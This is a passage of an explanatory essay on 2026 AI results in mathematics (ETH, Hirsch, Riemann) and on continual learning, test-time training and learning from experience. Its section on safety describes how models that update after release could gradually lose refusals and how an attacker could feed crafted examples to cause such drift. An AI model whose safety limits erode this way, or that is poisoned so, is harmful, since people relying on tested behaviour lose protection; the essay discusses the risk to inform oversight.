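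Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude research model produced the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (roughly ten million words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A label on the paper's page says that people understand "some parts" of the contents.

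Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found that it correctly states a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the idea. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the result. People did a good deal of work on these results, but in Anthropic's case all of it came after the discovery.

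The refutation matters to theorists because many of their results depend on the hypothesis or on a stronger version of it, which is also false. One such result concerns edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one string of letters into another. Backurs and Indyk proved that if the stronger hypothesis is true, no algorithm can compute edit distance much faster than the familiar quadratic one. Their theorem no longer rules out a faster algorithm, but researchers still have to find one or find another reason why none exists.

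The new algorithm counts as a discovery by the definition given earlier, but nobody will use it, so it will have no effect on productivity. Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's best version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The method doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem either, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

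### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

Linear programming is much closer to practice. Airlines, refineries and delivery companies use it to find the cheapest plan within a list of limits, where the cost and all the limits are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. The permitted plans form a polygon when there are two quantities, and a polyhedron in d dimensions when there are d. Each limit contributes at most one flat face, called a facet. If a best plan exists, there is normally one at a corner, and the simplex method looks for it by moving from corner to corner along the edges.

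In the early days of the subject, Warren Hirsch asked whether one can always walk between any two corners of a polyhedron with n facets in d dimensions along at most n − d edges. A cube, for example, has six facets and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the bound by only 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that the distance is always at most some fixed polynomial in n and d, remained open. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration that tried to settle it in 2010.

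OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on November 24, 2026. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the disproof to an unnamed internal model, which constructed a family of polyhedra whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts points out that the theorem is much stronger than the disproof required. Some polyhedra still require too many jumps even if a walker may jump between any two corners that share a face of some moderate dimension, instead of only between the ends of an edge.

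Huiberts hadn't read the proof when she wrote this, but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. She works on the field's open problems and had written about them. Her colleagues had been divided over which way the answer would go, so the result didn't just confirm what everybody expected.

In the same batch, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan had shown that the ellipsoid method takes a number of steps at most polynomial in n, d and L, where L is the number of binary digits needed to write down the data. The dependence on L is odd because if a refinery measures its costs to twenty decimal places instead of two, the ellipsoid method may need more additions and multiplications, and not just more time for each one. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations is at most a polynomial in n and d. Faisal reports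 that the proofs in the batch were machine-checked. According to Kalai, Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar where experts will study the results.

The two theorems are consistent. If two corners can be a superpolynomial number of edges apart, no method that only walks from corner to corner can be fast on every problem, so a fast algorithm has to move differently. Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that a version of the simplex method that slightly perturbs the limits runs in polynomial time. Working programs use this perturbation, and according to Huiberts, the disproof establishes that it makes a real difference compared with the textbook method.

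Even so, she expects the disproof to have little practical effect. According to an AI model she used, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real simplex programs also behave differently from the textbook version. OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, what it asked the model to do or how far its researchers steered the work, according to Faisal. How much people contributed to these two results before publication is therefore unknown.

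### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given number stays about as close to a simple formula as it can. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the Riemann hypothesis on its list of million-dollar problems in 2000.

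On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, posted a short statement that he had discovered a proof while working with Claude. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reported the statement the same day. Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean that also cover a generalisation of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions.

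A day later the organisations behind Lean and its library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, which addresses the worry about bugs. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he ran his own test of all 175,187 files, at the University of Waterloo, and found no errors.

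People contributed much more to this discovery than to Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine described months of repeated, expert-guided work by Alpöge with Claude, and contrasted this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), but judged that current AI could not have achieved it alone. On the evidence so far, he is probably right about this proof. The model may still have been more than an assistant, since nobody had found a proof by guiding human collaborators.

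Few people can say yet why the proof works. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge had earlier claimed it would exceed 250,000 pages, but admitted that this figure was a joke. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

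### How the models were built

These results would count most clearly against the need for a new paradigm if developers obtained them with current methods, but the companies have disclosed too little to establish whether they did. Anthropic's provenance statement for the 3-SAT paper gives a date, a token count and the human role, but nothing about the model's design or training. OpenAI did not name the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof in September or the one behind the November results. It told reporters that the September model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

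These unreleased models may therefore use methods that go beyond the current recipe. For example, a company could keep training a model on easier variants of the problem it is trying to solve. The weights would then no longer be fixed, so a success would provide little evidence for or against Cao's argument. The models may also simply be larger and better-trained versions of the public ones, and outsiders can't tell which is the case.

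Results from public models are more informative, because these models are at least visibly from the same product line as earlier chatbots. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, September 2026) presents a proof that came out of a conversation with ChatGPT-6 Astra. In the classic secretary problem, an employer tries to hire the best of a series of applicants but must accept or reject each one on the spot. A good strategy succeeds with probability 1/e, or about 37%. The proof extends that guarantee to choosing a whole set, subject to rules like those for independent vectors. While preparing to post it, the team found that four other researchers had posted the same theorem a day earlier, with an essentially identical approach.

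This proof shows that a chatbot available to outside researchers could settle an open question without any visible change of paradigm. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's training method, though, so even this proof can't establish that the method is unchanged.

### New theorems and new ideas

In 2026, language models found true and important statements that nobody had proved before. This refutes Cao's claim if he meant that they cannot do so, but it remains unclear whether the proofs contain the kind of ideas he has in mind.

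The earlier results do not seem to have involved fundamentally new ideas. In May 2026 OpenAI announced progress on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says that the tools were known but that their use in this area was apparently new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true, when they needed to look for a counterexample.

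Scientific American said another of these proofs combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suspects that a reputation for difficulty can keep mathematicians away from a problem, so models will keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard ones. This is a serious objection to any long list of solved problems, because a company that tries thousands and publishes its successes will fill the list with problems that happened to suit the model.

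The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain in this way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that for three decades people had named it in advance as the sign of dangerously advanced AI, rather than picking it out after it turned out to be easy. Even so, the proof appears to be built from existing mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper seems to draw on a similarly wide range of mathematics, judging by its 92 references, which include work on tensor networks and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that is an unexpected topic for a paper about logical formulas.

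Most human proofs also combine existing parts, and mathematicians often call a sufficiently unexpected combination a new idea. A weak point in Cao's argument is that fixed weights only limit what a model remembers from one task to the next. Within a task, the model can write down a new definition, prove facts about it and use them a thousand pages later, so the new concept can be in the text without being in the weights. Mathematicians will have to read the 2026 proofs to find out whether any of them introduced a concept they will adopt, as they adopted the concept of a group, and they have barely begun reading the 17 million lines of Lean.

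Another part of his view may still be right. Models did not solve more than nine in ten of OpenAI's October problems, and the Riemann proof apparently needed months of direction from an expert. These may be lasting gaps in what language models can do, or only gaps that current models haven't closed yet.

### What may follow

Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to Fortnow's post, fast algorithms for all such problems would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) time, and the new algorithm is much slower than that.

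In November both OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. In October OpenAI had found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and in November it proved this optimal for a standard model of computation. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes how the proof surprised Gasarch, who had thought that someone might improve on the method, or that a few weeks without an improvement might lead him to suspect it was optimal. Proving P ≠ NP would also require showing that something can't be done, and theorists had found such results very hard to obtain.

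At a dinner on the eve of the Riemann announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things any more. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he still believes P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Cao holds a similar position, and P versus NP may be the best test of it that anyone has proposed. But Fortnow acknowledges that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that within five years it was finding the proofs itself. He now says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

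The number of theory papers is growing, and Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects AI to add to it by making theorems easier to prove and write up. AI also makes it harder to tell what an author contributed. Many papers now disclose their use of AI, but Fortnow thinks people will word these disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once departments use them to judge candidates. Recommendation letters could help show what a candidate contributed, but AI seems to have written many of those too.

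Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) responds to the complaint that OpenAI's October papers were badly written. Fortnow says that early versions of human proofs are often just as bad, and that later authors tend to find simpler ones. A reader who gets stuck can now also ask an AI to explain the step. Such explanations don't help a department decide whom to hire. On hiring, Fortnow endorses a statement by theory faculty that asks committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test much more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them, for instance by having the candidate work through the mathematics at a blackboard.

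## Models that keep learning after training

A new employee usually gets better at a job over the first six months by doing it. A language model in the same job can read notes about earlier work, but its weights stay fixed, so practice doesn't make it more skilled. Tworek's complaint that models can't learn from their mistakes is about this limitation, and Cao's argument about new concepts depends on it. Researchers in continual learning want the weights to keep updating during use, without losing what the model has already learned.

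### Sutskever's fast learner

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever traced the problem to poor generalisation. He said a coding model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Today's models resemble the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

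Patel split the problem into two questions: why models need so much more data than people, and why they are so much harder to teach. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking and sharing code, without writing a program to score each lesson.

One possible answer is that evolution gives people an advantage. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, and thinks that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn them quickly and reliably, so he concludes that people may have a better learning method. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as spatial reasoning and planning.

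Sutskever suspects that people learn partly by using a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends, and a learner driver can sense bad driving without an examiner. Sutskever described a patient who lost his emotions to brain damage. The patient could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks, so emotions may supply part of the value function in people. Sutskever expects a value function to make reinforcement learning faster, but he thinks better generalisation needs something more basic. He said he had ideas about what that was but could not discuss them, so outsiders can't judge this part of the argument. He also allowed that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make people harder to match.

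Sutskever pictures a superintelligence on its first day as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but could become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error. He thinks the term AGI and the success of pretraining led people to imagine a system that already knows how to do everything. By that standard a person isn't an AGI either, because people lack most knowledge and learn what each job requires.

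This picture combines learning from few examples with retaining what is learned, and researchers can pursue the two separately. A current model can pick up a task from three examples in its prompt, but it loses the task when the conversation ends. Another system might update its weights for years and still need a million examples for every skill. Most work on continual learning aims to improve retention, and success at that would not by itself fix the poor generalisation that worries Sutskever most.

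### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

Simply continuing to run gradient descent on new data as it arrives usually fails, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), because the new data has either too much effect or too little. Developers with a lot of new data have therefore tended to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model.

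When new data has too much effect, a model loses skills it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A network stores all its skills in the same weights, so an update that improves its Portuguese can also shift weights it needs for chemistry. Ordinary training avoids this by mixing all the subjects, so that examples from each subject keep correcting changes that would harm it. A deployed model that learns only from Portuguese for a month gets no chemistry examples to correct those changes.

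Loss of plasticity is a different fault, in which the network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 classes to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and tested it on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was learning less well.

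On the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only the simplest boundaries between classes. The decline occurred across many network designs and settings. The team averaged the main results over 30 runs. Some popular training methods, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the decline worse.

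The team found the same fault in reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, an algorithm that developers have also used on language models. With floor friction held constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it was failing every episode. Most of the network's units (its artificial neurons) had gone dormant, and its weights had kept growing.

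Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training:

1. The program keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At long intervals it picks the least useful unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights.
3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.
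4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because a unit with zero outgoing weights would otherwise have the lowest score.

Replacement is rare. In one layer of 512 units, the team used a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, or about one unit every 200 steps.

Continual backpropagation kept the ImageNet network learning over 5,000 tasks. In another experiment, the team trained a network on five classes of image and added five more at a time until it had 100. An ordinary network finished 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes, while continual backpropagation removed the gap and reached 76% accuracy. A penalty on large weights, a much older technique already in common use, also prevented most of the damage on ImageNet.

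These results may not carry over to large language models, which would have been too expensive to test this way. In a cheaper test on handwritten digits, wider networks lost less plasticity, though even the widest lost some. The loss may also not appear over a small number of tasks, and a commercial model goes through only a few stages of training.

The image experiments also did little to address forgetting, because the team kept showing the network old classes to isolate plasticity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the study, has founded a company called Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode about the company, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, summarises Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish this. Replacing idle units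 gives a network room for new skills, but gradient descent can still overwrite the busy units that hold old skills.

### Training on the input itself

Test-time training changes weights while a model is reading. The text supplies its own training examples, so nobody has to label anything. After each piece of input, the program updates a set of weights W by

W_new = W − η∇ℓ

where ℓ is a loss that measures how badly W predicts some part of the input, ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss, and η sets the size of the step.

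Suppose, for example, that a memory has a single weight W and has to learn that the key k = 1 goes with the value v = 2. The loss is ℓ = (Wk − v)², so the gradient is 2k(Wk − v). If W starts at 0, the gradient is 2 × 1 × (0 − 2) = −4. With η = 0.25, the new weight is 0 − 0.25 × (−4) = 1. The memory now returns 1 instead of 0, and its loss has dropped from 4 to 1. A second step on the same pair would take W to 1.5.

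The same memory can also forget. If it is next trained on a pair with k = −1 and v = 2, the gradient is 6 and W falls from 1 to −0.5. This lowers the loss on the new pair from 9 to 2.25 but raises the loss on the old pair to 6.25, which is higher than before the first step.

Real systems do better because keys and values are long vectors and W is a matrix or a small network. When W is a matrix, updating it for one key doesn't change its output for keys at right angles to that one. But if each key has 1,000 numbers, at most 1,000 keys can all be at right angles to each other, so a long text eventually causes interference. Attention avoids this by storing every key and value separately, but its storage grows with the text, while W stays the same size.

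Google researchers led by Ali Behrouz built a larger version in *Titans* (2025). Its long-term memory is a small neural network inside the model that changes more when a token is surprising. The worse the memory predicts a token's value, the larger the gradient and the more strongly the token is stored. Some of the surprise carries over to the next few tokens, since important details often follow an unexpected event, and a forgetting term shrinks old contents to make room. Ordinary attention handles the most recent text. The team reported that Titans could find facts in inputs of more than two million tokens.

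This memory usually starts afresh with each new text, so it works more like a compressed context than like experience on the job. *Nested Learning*, which Behrouz and his colleagues published later in 2025, goes further by treating a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Ordinary models have only the two extremes, a context that changes with every token and weights that never change after training. Its test model, Hope, adds blocks that update at rates in between, so that faster blocks can hold recent details while slower ones protect lasting knowledge. The paper reports promising results in language modelling and continual learning, but with models of around a billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones.

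### Learning from a single problem

The strongest results for updating weights while a model is in use come from a method that isn't designed to retain what the model learns. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, TTT-Discover, in which a model practises on one unsolved problem until it finds a good solution. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates a small set of added weights. A run costs about $500.

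Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a researcher with an open problem needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose a safe strategy always earns 0.9, and a risky one earns 1.2 in a tenth of its attempts and 0.5 in the rest. The risky strategy averages only 0.57, so ordinary training would favour the safe one. With β = 20, the formula gives 18 for the safe strategy and 21.7 for the risky one. The method also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

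Paul Erdős posed one of the problems in 1955. One splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets and, for each possible difference, counts the pairs, with one number from each set, that differ by that amount. The goal is to make the largest count as small as possible, and by a known theorem, a suitable step function gives an upper bound on the answer. Another problem, the first autocorrelation inequality, is to determine how flat the distribution of the sum of two random numbers can be when both are drawn independently from the same distribution on a short interval.

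Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their method with two others that used the same model but kept its weights frozen. In the first, the model made 25,600 independent attempts. In the second, a program called OpenEvolve recorded earlier attempts and put selected ones in the prompt.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Frozen, independent attempts | Frozen, with a record | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
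| Erdős problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | 9,220 | not tested | 2,198 |
| Same program on an H100 chip (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | not tested | 1,161 |

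The improvement on the Erdős problem is 16 times as large as the earlier one by Google's AlphaEvolve, a frozen-model system, but it closes only about 2.5% of the gap between the best upper and lower bounds. Guesses from a frozen model accounted for more than a third of the improvement. Learning made a much bigger difference in the matrix task, where the goal was to speed up an operation that the protein-folding program AlphaFold relies on. TTT-Discover's code took 12% to 51% less time than the best human entry, depending on the chip, while the frozen model's best attempt was slower than the best human entry on every chip.

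The programming competition organisers who reviewed the code said it followed much the same strategy as the best human entry but carried it out better. They also warned that its lower-precision numbers might cause errors in full workloads.

Unusually, the team reported every problem it tried. On a biology task, removing noise from measurements of single cells, TTT-Discover raised the score from 0.64 to 0.71. It beat the best human score in a past programming contest by only 0.01%, tied the record for packing circles into a square, and did not beat the best human code on a second chip-programming task.

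A model that updated its own weights produced these results, and several of them count as discoveries by the definition given earlier. But the method avoids the hardest part of continual learning. Nobody needs the model afterwards, so it doesn't matter if 50 rounds on one problem make it worse at everything else. The method also needs a reward that can rise by small amounts, which most open questions don't provide.

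### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is the most closely watched attempt to build a model that learns on the job. He co-founded it in June 2024 and told Patel that it had enough computing power to test its ideas. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. When he spoke to Patel, SSI had raised only $3 billion, but it didn't have to spend any of that on serving customers.

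On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in SSI, along with access to NVIDIA's newest systems, and said that it had seen SSI's closely guarded research before agreeing. In a post quoted in Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI promised to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months and said that its research was now "worth scaling". Neither company disclosed the amount, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) cites a Reuters report of about $5 billion.

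The deal means at least one technically competent outsider found the research convincing, but NVIDIA also had a commercial motive. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicts that SSI will return the money by buying NVIDIA's processors. The announcement mentions only a "new research direction", and neither company said that SSI had solved continual learning.

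Claims about continual learning came from other people in August. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to launch its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the SSI investor Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to what would be the most important model release of the year, but didn't name the model or its developer. According to 机器之心, the commentator Andrew Curran shared a rumour he called unverified that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes then reported that unnamed experts believed SSI's model could update its weights as it read a document.

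SSI confirmed none of this, and the launch did not happen. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found that the company had released no model, product or paper by November 25, and that rumours of a release in October also proved false. SSI's work so far provides no public evidence on whether continual learning is possible in a large model or would improve generalisation.

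### Notes, long contexts and retraining

Developers may be able to get most of the benefit of continued learning without changing the weights after release. Much of what a new employee learns is facts, such as which supplier is unreliable and where the test data is. A model can keep these in a file and read them when it needs them. People can check and correct the file, delete a customer's details from it, and give it to a newer model. Learned weight changes apply only to the model that was trained, so a firm that had spent a year teaching its assistant might have to start again when a better model came out.

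According to the figures given earlier, training a model on a manual once takes about as much computation as having it read the manual three times. A firm that uses the manual thousands of times might therefore save money by training on it, if the model could learn it in one or a few passes. But the firm can also store and reuse the intermediate results of reading, which removes much of the saving.

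Written memory works less well for skills. A chess player learns much less from a book on strategy than from a thousand games, because a strong player's judgement is hard to put into words. The same may be true of writing fast code for a particular chip. Long notes can also fill the model's context. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer.

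The three mathematical problems give a direct but imperfect comparison between notes and weight updates. With the same model and number of attempts, updating the weights gave better results on all three, but the truncated answers put OpenEvolve at a disadvantage. TTT-Discover also used more computation, since it trained on its attempts as well as generating them. AlphaEvolve, which keeps its weights frozen, still holds the record on the second inequality, but it used larger models from Google, and its developers suggested some of the ideas. A better starting model and some human advice can evidently make up for a lack of learning, at least on some problems.

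*CURIO* (2026), posted in October, adds a reward for curiosity to test-time reinforcement learning and compares the resulting method with TTT-Discover and with searches that use a frozen model. Its tasks include six open mathematical problems and the single-cell task. These experiments can show which method finds the best answer to one problem. To find out whether a model gets better at a job with experience, researchers would need to give two copies the same months of work, let one keep notes and the other update its weights, and then test both on new tasks and on their old skills.

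Frequent retraining is the third alternative. A developer can collect experience from many users, mix it with the old data to prevent forgetting, and release an improved model every few months. This suits general skills such as programming better than the needs of a single laboratory or firm, whose private data the developer may never see. The developer also has little reason to teach a model about one customer's equipment.

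### What lasting learning would change

Scientists could benefit most from a model that learns from failed experiments. Laboratories rarely publish these, so pretraining data contains few of them, and many involve details such as how one machine behaves on humid days. Notes could store the individual results, but a model that could learn from dozens of results instead of millions might also gain a sense of which experiments are likely to work. This could help scientists choose experiments, though each one would still take as long as before.

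Firms would gain most in jobs for which nobody has built a training environment. A company could teach a model by correcting its work, as it would teach a person. Patel raised the possibility that copies of the model working in different jobs would then pool what they had learned, which people can't do, and so become able to do every job in the economy. Sutskever thought that very rapid growth was possible in that case, but said its speed was hard to predict because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds. Two copies might also change the same weights in conflicting ways, which would make pooling difficult, and a shared model might reveal one company's trade secrets to a competitor.

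Learning after release also weakens safety testing. Developers test a fixed set of weights, and the results apply to every copy. If a thousand firms each had a copy that updated daily, there would be a thousand new, untested models every day. 机器之心 points out that updates large enough to teach a model something may also change its behaviour and safety limits unpredictably. The change could be too gradual to notice. If each update made a model 1% less likely to refuse dangerous requests, testers might miss the effect of any single update, but after 100 updates the model would refuse only 37% as often as at first. An attacker could also try to cause such a change by feeding the model examples chosen for that purpose.

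The risk is smaller when learning is temporary. A model with a memory like Titans' can return to its tested weights after each text, and a user of TTT-Discover can delete the added weights once the problem is solved. If a model kept what it learned, its developer would need to test it repeatedly against the original version and save copies so that a bad update could be undone. Globes reports that experts expect SSI's approach to preserve safety restraints that were lost in earlier attempts to have models learn during use, but this is speculation without a model to test. Sutskever told Patel that he now thinks it is more important to release powerful AI gradually. For a model that learns during use, a gradual release would also have to limit how much the model could change between tests.

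## Agents that learn from their own experience

A model that learned on the job would get new training data from its own work instead of from human-written text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed making this the main source of data for AI. They argued that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They also thought that a system that imitates people can become competent but probably not much better than people, because human text doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They wrote that an agent that can't test its ideas against the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". For example, a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300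 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments.

The agent Silver and Sutton propose would have one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of many separate conversations, and could accept a short-term loss to reach a long-term goal. It would act directly, for instance by operating a telescope or a robotic arm, and could develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language. Most importantly, it would learn from what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards, which come from the results of its actions. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by people who eat the cake, not by an expert who reads the recipe and predicts whether the cake will be good. An agent that learns only from the expert's predictions can't discover a good recipe that the expert would reject.

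Their main recent example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cited DeepSeek's R1. Both systems began with human data, so they are evidence for adding experience to that data, not for replacing it. The same is probably true of the theorems of 2026. Models that had learned from human text went beyond it, which counts against a fixed limit, but they may have done so because they were also trained against automatic checkers.

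### Temporal-difference learning

An agent whose stream of experience lasts for years can't wait until the end to be scored. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards usually scores a model only at the end of an attempt. Patel points out that the model then learns only a small, roughly fixed number of bits from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, lets an agent learn after every step.

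The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from a situation s onwards. It takes a step, receives a reward r (often zero) and finds itself in a new situation s'. It then computes

error = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms are a new estimate of the value of s, and the last is the old estimate. The agent moves V(s) part of the way towards the new estimate.

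Suppose a robot has to pass through rooms A, B and C, and earns a reward of 1 when it leaves C. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects half of each error:

| After attempt | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the second attempt, for example, the move from B to C gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for B rises by half of that, 0.225. Knowledge of the reward spreads back one room per attempt. Once the estimates have settled, the robot can learn from an attempt before finishing it. If it takes a wrong turn out of A into a room worth only 0.2, the error is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 = −0.63, and it can correct its behaviour immediately.

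Sutskever thinks today's models lack this kind of value function. Gerald Tesauro used temporal-difference learning in the 1990s to build a master-level backgammon program, and Transformer notes that neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system works the same way.

### How AlphaZero passed human play

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver led, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without any human games. It used one network that took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The weights started out random, and training repeated this cycle:

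1. Before each move, the program searched ahead through 800 simulated continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore.
2. It chose a move, favouring those that the search had explored most, and played on against itself until the game ended.
3. Gradient descent shifted the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result.
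4. The program used the improved network in its next games.

Searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to pick those moves without searching, so the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from the final results of games rather than from temporal differences, which was practical because games are short.

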